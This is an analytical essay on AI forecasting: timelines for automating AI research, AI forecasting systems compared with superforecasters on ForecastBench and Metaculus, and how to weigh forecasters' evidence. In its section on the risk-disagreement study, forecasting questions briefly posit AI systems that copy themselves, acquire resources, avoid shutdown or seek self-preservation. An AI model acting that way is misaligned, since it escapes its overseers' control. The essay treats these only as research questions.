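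The authors had not foreseen it. In August, even the model with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. This counts against the model but in favour of the broader view that automation could come quickly, and the authors say that they have not worked out why it was wrong. They had already revised their dates several times. These are Kokotajlo's medians for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers:

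| Date of forecast | Median |
|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports the first revision. The authors' expected dates had moved later during 2025, which suggests they respond to evidence in both directions. In November, all of them expected companies to reach a harder milestone, an AI that could replace a company's human researchers, in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

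In the same month, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced that he had changed his mind over the previous three months. Early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) he expects AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. He had watched AI go from struggling to add four-digit numbers in 2023 to solving a famous open problem in 2026. He argues that AI is strongest where results can be checked, as proofs can, and that companies can also check whether a new training method works. Better methods would be valuable to them even if AI never came up with deep new theories.

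Patel's earlier position was reasonable. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he recalls arguing for a year and a half that models' poor ability to learn limits their usefulness, and he still rejects the idea that current systems could automate all office work. He changed his mind about whether AI research needs that ability. His new view is not independent support for the AI Futures Project's forecast, because both cite the METR report.

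Erdil still expects a longer wait, though a shorter one than he used to. A 2025 podcast episode with him and Tamay Besiroglu was titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. In the November discussion *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), his median for full automation is 2040. He gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself through many rounds of research on a roughly fixed supply of computing power and data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that it can.

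There will soon be some evidence on their disagreement, but it will be limited. If such an AI arrives before 2029, the result will favour Kokotajlo by at least 2.5 to 1. If it doesn't, the result will favour Erdil by at least 1.6 to 1. For 2027, Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game sold on the online store Steam, and robots that do simple chores such as folding laundry at about human speed. These forecasts are also bold, but if they come true, they will not show that he was right to expect a slower transformation. Measuring how fast AI research speeds up when computing power isn't growing any faster would give more direct evidence.

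## AI forecasting systems compared with superforecasters

An AI forecasting system can answer more questions in a week than a superforecaster does in a year, so its record should be much easier to judge than one person's essay or scenario. Most of these systems combine a language model with a program that searches for news, collects several forecasts from the model and combines them. Evaluators prefer to test the systems on events that have not happened yet, because a model trained on text about an event may have memorized the outcome.

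### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, also runs ForecastBench, the main test that sets AI systems against superforecasters. Each round works as follows:

1. The institute assembles 500 questions. Half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus. The other half are dataset questions, which a program writes from templates and data series such as share prices and economic statistics.
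2. Forecasters submit their probabilities on a due date ten days after the institute builds the set. With each market question they see the market's price from the day the institute built it.
3. As questions resolve, the institute computes each forecaster's squared errors and adjusts them for difficulty.
4. It gives the market and dataset halves equal weight and converts the result to a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Always saying 50% scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100.

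The main leaderboard measures a market question's difficulty by the squared error of the market's price on the day forecasts were due. The adjusted score is the forecaster's squared error minus the market's, so zero means as good as the market and a negative score means better. If the market's price is 70%, a forecaster predicts 80% and the event happens, the adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. If the event doesn't happen, it is 0.64 − 0.49 = 0.15. Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how forecasters did on them.

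The superforecaster panel and the latest models have no questions in common, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, so the comparison between them depends entirely on the adjustment. The panel's 39 superforecasters forecast once, in July 2024. Dominus (2026), an independent analysis of the leaderboard's code and data in *The Copier Line*, counts 57 of the panel's market questions that had resolved by August 2026. On those questions, the panel's squared error was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100, so the panel's adjusted score is −0.017.

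An adjustment like this can go wrong if beating the market is easier on hard questions, and Dominus found that it is. When the market's error rises by one unit, the average forecaster's error rises by only about two thirds of a unit. But the superforecasters' mix of questions was not unusually favourable to them, and correcting for it would change their score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

The published index is less stable than the adjusted score. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although none of their forecasts had changed. The institute converts adjusted scores to the index by adding back the market's average error over all resolved questions, and that average had risen by 37%. An AI system's index from August therefore can't be compared directly with the superforecasters' index from April.

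### The claim of parity

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Early that month the superforecasters' median forecast still ranked first overall, with an index of 69.3, according to Lightning Rod, a company in the field. But the p-value for the difference between the superforecasters and the best system, from the startup Cassi, was 0.41, which means that if the two were equally accurate, a difference at least that large would arise by luck 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, the first named system to do so. The institute considered this important because market questions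 often require judgement about unusual events, whereas dataset questions reward looking up base rates.

The small human sample limits what any such test could show. In Dominus's analysis, Cassi beat the market by 0.022 and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017, each with a standard error of about 0.009. Since the two sets of questions don't overlap, the 0.005 difference between these figures has a standard error of about 0.012, more than twice its size. Cassi can reduce its half of that error by answering more questions, but reducing the rest would require new human forecasts.

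Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project and sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputed the announcement. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared constantly improving machines with people's performance in 2024, and that those people were not working as superforecasters normally do. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* says that they answered many questions under severe time pressure and without teams. About eight people answered each question, while a basic commission from the company uses at least 16, who can revise their forecasts as news arrives. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the Good Judgment Project's experiments support its point about teamwork, so the result is best read as parity with superforecasters who worked mostly alone in 2024.

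A reader of an earlier Forecasting Research Institute post raised the opposite objection, that comparing one AI system with the median of a crowd is unfair to the AI because a crowd's median usually beats its typical member. This objection applies less to Cassi, whose system combines forecasts from several models.

Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test of forecasts of the US central bank's interest rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system did only as well as the market, and its written reasoning relied on market prices. A week before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters were 100% sure of a cut, while the market-implied probability was in the low 90s and the AI's forecast was below 90%. The bank did cut rates, but a forecast of 100% gave that outcome only about 1.09 times the probability that a forecast of 92% did, so this is very little evidence of greater skill.

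In the newest standings that Dominus gives, from August 2026, Cassi led the superforecasters on market questions, 76.6 to 75.6. The institute planned to survey superforecasters again in the fall. By November, the blogger Scott Alexander was writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions.

### Teams of bots against professionals

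Metaculus compares people and machines more directly, because both answer the same questions at the same time. In its bot tournaments, programs forecast without human help, and a team of ten professional forecasters answers about 100 of the questions. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so that bots can't copy them. It picks the ten bots for the opposing team by their results on the questions the professionals didn't answer, so luck that helped a bot get picked doesn't raise the team's score against the professionals.

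The head-to-head score is 100 times the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened. A score of −20 means that the bot team's probability for the actual outcome was typically about 18% lower than the professionals'. These are the results so far:

| Contest | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
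| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The interval for that result is derived from the reported p-value of 0.935.

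Bots showed no clear improvement over the first four contests, then closed nearly the whole gap with the professionals. The change from the second quarter of 2025 to spring 2026 is about four standard errors, too large to attribute to luck. The near-tie is less certain, because a contest as noisy as the summer one would detect a true lead of 9 points only four times out of five, and smaller leads less often. In the spring, the professionals were more accurate on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by more when they won. The average therefore depends heavily on a limited number of questions where the professionals did badly.

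Individual professionals still outperformed individual bots. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. The summer result is strong for the professionals because 274 bots took part, so there were many more chances for a bot to finish first by luck.

### Copying the market

Forecasters on ForecastBench can do well on market questions by repeating the price they see. Good Judgment points out that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt and matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute itself had reported this.

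Dominus calculated that a forecaster who only copied the market price from the prompt would score 70.9 on the index. This is slightly below the market's own score because the price in the prompt is ten days older than the one used to set the difficulty. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than 70.9. The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, which is hardly better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it, which is lower than they would have scored by submitting the price unchanged.

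The superforecasters also saw the market prices and mentioned them in some of their written explanations. Starting from the price is sensible for anyone who wants the best probability, but the resulting score mostly measures the market's skill. People often need a forecaster because no market covers their question, and then there is no price to copy. However, a forecast close to the price doesn't prove copying, since a good independent forecaster would often agree with a good market.

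Dominus tested 527 entries and found 442 significantly worse than the market price and none significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. Without that correction, Cassi and the superforecasters were significantly better, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus considers it fair to skip the correction for these two because other people had already singled them out. That is right for the superforecasters, whom the institute recruited before anyone knew their scores, but doubtful for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it was at the top of the same leaderboard.

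Cassi's lead over the market is also close to what luck could produce. Dominus counts 90 entries whose true edge might be zero. If all of them had zero edge and each had scores as noisy as Cassi's, the luckiest would on average appear to beat the market by about 0.022, which is Cassi's measured lead. This assumes their luck is independent, but many entries use the same underlying models, so the luckiest would probably show a somewhat smaller lead.

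### Thousands of questions from one short period

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) asks AI systems to forecast events that people are betting on at Polymarket. The systems must commit to encrypted forecasts before anyone reveals theirs, so nobody can copy a rival or change a forecast later. An AI's edge over the market is the market's squared error minus the AI's. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting an edge of 0.02 with 80% power takes about 350 resolved predictions, and an edge of 0.01 about four times as many.

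Extending the same rule gives the numbers for smaller edges:

| True edge over the market | Predictions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 350 |
| 0.01 | 1,400 |
| 0.008 | 2,200 |
| 0.003 | 15,500 |

The power formula used earlier for pairs of forecasters gives nearly the same number of questions for an edge of 0.02, but halving the edge to 0.01 only about doubles that number. The formula assumes that the better forecaster's probabilities are exactly right, so a smaller edge comes with smaller disagreements and therefore less noise. The fourfold rule suits a system that keeps disagreeing with the market by about 14 percentage points but is right only slightly more often than it is wrong, because its noise stays the same as its edge shrinks. Real AI systems are probably more like this than like a perfect forecaster.

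An AI system can answer 15,500 questions, which no superforecaster could do, but questions from the same few weeks share causes. Suppose a system answers 3,000 questions in a month, and the correlation between its results on any two of them is only 0.02. By the formula that reduced 200 state election results to about eight, the 3,000 questions provide as much information as 3,000 / (1 + 2,999 × 0.02), or about 49, independent questions. At that correlation, asking more questions in the same month can never raise the number above 50.

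Early leads on ForecastBench can fade quickly. Its preliminary leaderboard ranks a system once 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, typically about ten days after the system enters. In March 2026 four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters, but by mid-April three of them were below. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters, so the general trend of AI systems overtaking them was real even though some of the first leads were spurious.

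Open contests with fewer questions are noisier still. The Metaculus Cup, where people and bots compete directly, has about fifty questions a season. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* found that only two of the people in the spring 2026 top ten were also there partway through the summer. Two bots also repeated, while another that had done well in the spring had fallen to 40th. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot led the summer contest and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with one of the competing companies, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

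### Records that belong to a predecessor

An AI system's track record goes out of date faster than a person's because companies replace models within months. Metaculus collected the forecasts for its spring contest between January and mid-April 2026 and published its main analysis in September. The best of its own bots used OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which had successors by then. ForecastBench adds a system to its main leaderboard only after 50 days. By the time a record is long enough to trust, users are usually consulting a different model, sometimes under the same product name.

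When a new AI model replaces an old one, the loss of the old model's track record does little harm on ordinary questions. Newer models have usually forecast better, so the old record tends to understate what the successor can do. The problem is more serious for crises. An economist who went through 2008 could use that experience in 2020. But if severe shocks come about once a decade, no AI model will have a record from two of them, because the model that performed well in the last crisis will no longer be in use when the next one arrives.

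Evaluators could avoid the wait for outcomes by asking a new model about past events, which is called backtesting. However, the model may have read about the outcome in training, or its search tool may return an article published after the question's date. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes a tool that restricts searches to pages published before each question's date and contains 287 questions from nine fields, including finance, health and geopolitics. The restriction does not remove what the model already learned in training.

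Even when the outcome of a question has not leaked to a model, more recent training data can give it an advantage. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that runs its own backtests, notes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had training data from closer to the dates of its questions than most rivals did, so it had more information about the news at the time and could search more precisely. The models that FutureSearch compares have training cutoffs from June 2025 to May 2026, so part of the differences between them may come from how recent their training data is. The review *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) lists leakage and reliance on backtests among the main reasons that the evidence on AI forecasting remains mixed.

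### Errors that models share

Evidence from simulated worlds suggests that AI systems' errors are often correlated, so consulting several systems may give less protection against the faults of any one of them. Lee and colleagues asked 24 models about unlikely events in a simulated city, such as disasters, whose true probabilities averaged 1.5%. Every model overestimated these probabilities, with average forecasts between 5% and 30%. In a simulated strategy game, the true probabilities of the unlikely events averaged 2%, and the models' average forecasts ranged from 13% to 34%.

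The models also underestimated growth. When they forecast quantities in the strategy game 150 turns ahead, about 56% of outcomes were above the value that the models had given only a 25% chance of being exceeded. They made the same error when forecasting historical measles cases in the United States. Lee and colleagues ran the models with little reasoning, and the size of the overestimate for rare events depended on how they asked, so better prompts might reduce these errors. But averaging forecasts cannot remove them, just as it could not have corrected the shared underestimate of AI progress in the 2022 tournament.

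Even when the errors vary in direction, correlation limits the value of a larger panel. The formula for the effective number of questions also gives the number of independent models that a panel is worth. The correlations here are only illustrations:

| Correlation between models' errors | Worth of 10 models | Worth of 274 models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

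In Metaculus's spring results, the best single bot scored −4.5 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, so combining a few bots helped modestly. Larger teams did worse. In the summer, all 274 bots together scored −12.1, while the best ten scored −0.3, because the extra bots were weaker and added too little independent information to make up for it. The builder of one leading bot included xAI's Grok because its errors correlated weakly with those of the other models.

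Human and AI forecasters can also share errors. Alexander reports that the top forecasters of both kinds have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. An AI system did so in September. A panel that combined superforecasters with AI systems would have made almost the same error.

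### Testing forecasters through a shock

No published comparison of AI systems with superforecasters covers a shock on the scale of 2008 or 2020. ForecastBench's human panel dates from July 2024, and Metaculus's contests began in the third quarter of that year. The company Good Judgment cites an example from a smaller crisis, the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. Futures prices shifted to imply that the Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates, but superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, and they were right. Good Judgment argues that an AI system anchored to market prices would have moved with the market. This is plausible, but nobody tested an AI system at the time, and the company chose the example.

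AI forecasting systems did poorly on questions about rapid AI progress, the closest they have come to facing an abnormal period. Most other questions are closer to routine. Dominus found that about half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which means traders already consider the outcomes nearly certain.

A real-world test would have to be running before the shock. Evaluators could pay a panel of superforecasters to answer the same questions as AI systems every week, with team discussion and updates, and keep fixed copies of some openly available models so that the same system forecasts before and after the shock. They could hide market prices from half of the forecasters to see which ones depend on them. As with the US output forecasts of 2020, they would also need to define the abnormal period beforehand and score it separately.

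Simulated worlds could supply many shocks without waiting for real ones. Lee and colleagues already have part of such a test. In a simulated epidemic among 5,000 people, they asked models how many would become infected if a quarter, half or 90% of the population were vaccinated on day 21. They then replayed the epidemic at each level of vaccination to find the true range of outcomes. All 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. When forecasting the epidemic without vaccination, however, only 7 of 24 models beat standard epidemic equations applied to the same information.

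The models had information about the vaccine, but real shocks often change conditions before anyone notices. A harder version of the test would double the disease's transmission rate without announcing it, show forecasters the case counts a few days later, and measure how quickly each forecaster adjusted. Results from the strategy game suggest that the hard part would be adjusting by the right amount. When Lee and colleagues revealed a true fact about the game's future that should have changed a forecast noticeably, models adjusted in the right direction about nine times out of ten, but often by too much or too little, and on average their forecasts did not improve.

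The test would mainly need to measure whether the systems that forecast best in unchanged worlds also forecast best in changed ones. Existing results hint that rankings depend on the world. On questions with middling probabilities, the rank correlation between the models' accuracy and their general ability was 0.80 in the simulated city but only 0.18 in the strategy game. Such a test would avoid most of the luck in real records, but simulators follow fixed rules, some of which a model may know from its training, and the test could include only shocks that a designer had thought of.

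## Evidence about forecasters beyond their scores

No forecaster, human or machine, has a track record on transformative AI, and a few years of questions about AI progress may provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent questions. People deciding whom to believe will therefore also look at forecasters' arguments, credentials, motives and test results. The evidence is much better for some of these guides to forecasting skill than for others.

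### A novice and two experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice, who doesn't know enough to check experts' claims directly, can reasonably trust one of two experts who disagree. He lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, appraisals by third parties (including degrees and other credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

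Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these. Novices can use them because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only experts can judge today. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but everyone there that day will know. A correct answer is also stronger evidence of skill when there were many possible answers. A doctor who picks the right medicine out of tens of thousands probably didn't guess. By the same reasoning, a forecaster who correctly predicts the order of several developments in AI shows more skill than one who correctly answers a single yes-or-no question.

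Nobody can check forecasts about transformative AI yet, which leaves the other four sources of evidence. One is the arguments experts make. Novices usually can't judge an expert's premises, but they can notice when one of two experts answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as modest evidence of expertise and warns that skilled debaters can look better informed than they are.

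Counting how many experts agree is riskier, because they may not have formed their views independently. Suppose a novice knows that one expert expects AI to automate research by 2030, and then learns that a second expert agrees. If the second would agree 80% of the time when the claim is true and 40% of the time when it is false, the agreement doubles the odds that it is true. If the second tends to follow the first, and would agree 80% of the time either way, the agreement adds nothing. Goldman's extreme case is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so their agreement adds no evidence. *When experts disagree* (2006) replies that this principle doesn't hold in general. For example, people who choose their guru carefully provide some evidence that the guru is reliable, even if they repeat everything the guru says. But forecasters of rapid AI progress influence each other,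 so agreement among ten of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent forecasters.

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because they show that established experts accept someone's methods and basic beliefs. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that its holder understands the field but weaker evidence of forecasting skill, since experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall in the 2022 tournament.

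Evidence of bias is often the easiest kind for a novice to find. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. In AI, though, company leaders benefit when investors expect rapid progress, and researchers who work on AI risk benefit when donors take the risk seriously. These interests are a reason to discount both groups' claims, but they seldom show which group is right.

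*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic and argues for giving up on solving Goldman's problem. People who have to plan for AI can't suspend judgement, so even weak evidence about experts is worth using if they don't overrate it, though giving up may be sensible for those who don't have to decide.

### A one-hour test of forecasting ability

Psychological tests can measure skill without waiting years for outcomes. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes one that takes an hour. In some of its tasks, people continue patterns, reason about probabilities, or apply a stated rule to a decision. One task checks whether they mistake 9 in 100 for a bigger chance than 1 in 10. In another, they receive new information and judge how much a probability should change. The test also includes real forecasting questions, which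 take a month or more to resolve.

Scores on the test explain 75% of the variance in people's forecasting accuracy. An earlier version explained more than 60%, or about 40% without its forecasting questions. Sensitivity to base rates and skill at updating probabilities predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence.

These percentages can be converted into the length of an equivalent track record. The formula used earlier for the Good Judgment Project gives a record of n independent questions a weight of n/(n + 32). A test that explains a share v of the variation in skill is therefore worth 32v/(1 − v) questions:

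| Share of variation explained | Equivalent number of independent questions |
|---|---|
| 40% | 21 |
| 60% | 48 |
| 75% | 96 |

If this is right, an hour of testing is better evidence of skill than one season of the project, in which people answered about 60 questions. The conversion assumes that the people tested differ in skill as much as the project's volunteers did, and that the test predicts skill itself rather than a noisy score. The test also includes a short track record, so it is not a pure alternative to one.

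The test identifies poor forecasters better than it identifies the best ones. The top 20% of people who took it forecast about as accurately as superforecasters, but a third of superforecasters scored below the 75th percentile. Well-known AI forecasters would probably all do fairly well on it, so it would separate them less than the table suggests. People with high scores can also forecast badly in an unfamiliar regime. Most superforecasters do well on the test, but as a group they badly underestimated AI progress in 2022.

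*Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2021) describes a way to score forecasters before outcomes are known, by how close their forecasts are to the crowd's combined forecast. The combined forecast is usually fairly accurate, but the crowd was wrong about AI progress, so the people who shared its error would have received the best proxy scores.

### Clues in written reasons

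Forecasters often explain their probabilities, and the explanations carry some information about accuracy. In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) studied 55,099 forecasts with written explanations by 2,284 users of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. They ranked the users by standardised Brier score and compared the writing of the best 500 and the worst 500.

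The best forecasters' explanations were about 50% longer than those of the worst. They used more numbers and more expressions of uncertainty, quoted outside sources more often, and showed less emotion. They also focused more on past events and less on the present and future. The best forecasters typically used phrases such as "it seems unlikely" and "based on the", while the worst typically used "it will be".

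Zong and colleagues then trained programs to tell good forecasters from bad ones by their writing alone. Guessing would be right half the time. The most accurate program, based on the early language model BERT, was right 77% of the time when separating the best 200 forecasters from the worst 200, and 65% of the time when separating the best 1,000 from the worst 1,000, who together were nearly all the forecasters.

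If both skill and the program's ratings follow bell curves, sorting people into the better and worse halves with 65% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45. The ratings would then explain about a fifth of the variation in skill and, by the formula above, be about as informative as results on 8 independent questions. This is a rough figure. Most users had made about ten forecasts, so luck probably put some in the wrong half, and the writing may be a better guide to true skill than 65% suggests.

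Writing style is a poor guide to forecasting skill when people know that others are judging it, because anyone can write "it seems unlikely" or quote a source. The stylistic clues also come from ordinary geopolitical questions, where the past usually helps predict what happens next. In an argument about transformative AI, they would favour whoever reasons from historical base rates, but the two sides disagree partly about whether those base rates still apply. For AI forecasts, checking whether someone's reasons lead to intermediate predictions that others can test is more useful.

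### Searching for questions that would change minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find such intermediate predictions by having 22 people who disagreed about AI work together for eight weeks (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the 2022 tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. Skeptics typically spent 80 hours on the project and concerned participants 31.

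The two sides disagreed about the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% during the project, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously, not because of the skeptics' arguments. Both sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of their disagreement.

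#### How the project measured a question's value

Participants and staff suggested about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. Most would resolve by 2030. The institute collected ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and more careful forecasts, of about an hour each, on four questions. For each question, participants gave the probability of a Yes and their estimate of the risk if the answer was Yes. The researchers then calculated the estimate after a No, using the fact that someone's current estimate must equal the average of their estimates after a Yes and after a No, weighted by the probability of each answer. For example, someone who puts the risk at 20% now, gives a 35% chance of Yes, and would raise the estimate to 28% after a Yes must lower it to 15.7% after a No.

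A question is valuable to someone if they expect its answer to make them better informed about the risk. The log score, described earlier, provides a measure of this. Someone who believes that the risk is p expects a log score of

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

where lower is better. If they give a probability c to a Yes, and their estimate would become p₁ after a Yes and p₀ after a No, the value of the question is the expected improvement:

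H(p) − c H(p₁) − (1 − c) H(p₀).

The most valuable question possible would reveal whether the catastrophe happens. Its value is H(p), and the researchers expressed every other question's value as a percentage of that. The question in the example above has about 2% of the maximum value.

#### How much the answers would change

When Rosenberg and colleagues took each participant's own most valuable question, the median value was only 5.3% of the maximum for the concerned group and 9.5% for the skeptics. For example, a question with a value of about 5% would lower a 25% estimate of the risk to 6% if the answer was Yes, which had a 20% chance, and raise it to 30% if the answer was No.

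The question that would narrow the disagreement most was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by the end of 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the wild. For a typical pair of opponents, with estimates of 0.2% and 22.9%, learning the answer would close about 5% of the gap on average. Most of that would come from the concerned person becoming less worried if METR found nothing. If METR found these abilities, the median skeptic's estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%, but the median skeptic gave such a finding only a 1% chance.

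Very low estimates can't be expected to move much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because their possible future estimates must average out to today's. For both the concerned group and the skeptics, the most valuable question before 2030 was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. The concerned group's question was about five named alignment researchers, whose views would not have moved the median skeptic at all.

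As in the 2022 tournament, a question helps people decide whom to trust only if the two sides give clearly different probabilities. If people want to know whom to trust about the long run, the answer must also matter to the long-run question. Rosenberg and colleagues' figures show that few questions meet both conditions. The table's ratios compare the two groups' median probabilities for each answer. The last column shows the concerned group's median estimate of the risk after a Yes and after a No.

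| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics | A Yes favours the concerned by | A No favours the skeptics by | Risk after Yes / No |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% | 8 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 | 21% / 21% |
| Four peer-reviewed examples of AI models seeking resources, self-preservation or similar subgoals | 65% | 14% | 4.6 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 | 21% / 21% |
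| METR finds the dangerous abilities described above | 25% | 1% | 25 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 | 25% / 23% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6.7 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 6% / 32% |

The questions about testing and peer-reviewed examples would show which side forecasts AI developments better, whatever the answers, but neither group's median estimate of the risk would change. The questions about METR and the alignment researchers matter more to the concerned group's estimate, but both sides expect a No, so that answer would hardly favour either side.

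People who write such questions can improve on this by collecting conditional forecasts before they choose the final set, then keeping the questions that divide the two sides and that both consider relevant. Both sides also have to trust whoever decides the answer, which rules out a panel chosen by one side. The wording needs testing too. For example, participants on both sides thought it mattered whether AI systems tend to seek power, but they doubted that "peer-reviewed examples" would settle the question, because weak demonstrations would count.

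However, conditional forecasts are fragile. In ten-minute forecasts, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk rose to 37% on the condition that AI caused two deadly incidents of increasing size by 2030. When participants spent about an hour on a version of the same question, the figure was 17%, lower than their starting estimate. Participants also disagreed on a longer-range question. Ten said that world economic growth of more than 15% in some year before 2070 would raise the risk from AI, eight said it would lower the risk, and four said it would make no difference.

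Part of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They also gave similar probabilities to a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Records on the pace of AI can help with the disagreement about timing, but not with the question of how dangerous very capable AI would be.

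### Combining the guides

A forecaster's record, test score and written reasons can be combined by counting each as a number of independent questions. The estimate starts from the group average, which counts as 32 questions because of shrinkage. Suppose the record suggests a lead of x₁ over the group and is worth m₁ questions, and the test and the written reasons suggest leads of x₂ and x₃ and are worth m₂ and m₃ questions. The estimated lead is then

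(m₁x₁ + m₂x₂ + m₃x₃) / (32 + m₁ + m₂ + m₃).

Evidence from a period with different conditions should count as fewer questions, because a forecaster who leads in a pandemic may trail in normal years. Someone who expects conditions to be only partly alike might count 8 questions as 4.

Take two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, who both answered the same 60 questions about AI over three years. Because the questions share causes, assume that they are worth 8 independent ones. Ana's Brier score is 0.10 better than the group average, and Ben's equals the average. Ben did better on the reasoning tasks of the proficiency test, which are worth about 21 questions, and Ana's written reasons are somewhat more convincing. These are the leads that each guide suggests before any shrinkage, with the number of questions it is worth if conditions stay the same and if AI takes over most AI research:

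| Guide | Ana's lead | Ben's lead | Worth if conditions stay the same | Worth if AI does most AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group average | 0 | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| AI record | 0.10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Test | 0 | 0.04 | 21 | 10 |
| Written reasons | 0.03 | 0.01 | 8 | 4 |
| **Estimated lead, same conditions** | **0.015** | **0.013** | | |
| **Estimated lead, AI does most AI research** | **0.007** | **0.009** | | |

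The numbers are illustrative, including the assumption that a test of general reasoning keeps about half its value under new conditions and the AI record keeps only a quarter. The record loses more of its value because some of Ana's lead may come from a habit of expecting fast progress. With the test worth 10 questions and the written reasons worth 4, Ana and Ben would be level if the record kept 40% of its value.

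Ana's lead of 0.10 in the raw scores almost disappears in either case, and the two estimates differ by at most about 0.003. Someone relying on these numbers should average Ana's and Ben's forecasts, which in the 2022 tournament would have helped more than choosing the better group. The calculation also assumes that the guides' errors are unrelated. If the program that rated Ana's reasons learned from people who think like her, her written reasons should count for less.

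### The objection from a new regime

Transformative AI might change conditions so much that no earlier record applies. Nobody has forecast a world in which AI systems do most research, so one could argue that every forecaster's record should count as zero questions. The formula then gives everyone the group average, and the sensible policy is to take the median forecast of a broad group. But the result would depend almost entirely on which group is used. In the institute's project, the skeptics' median was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%.

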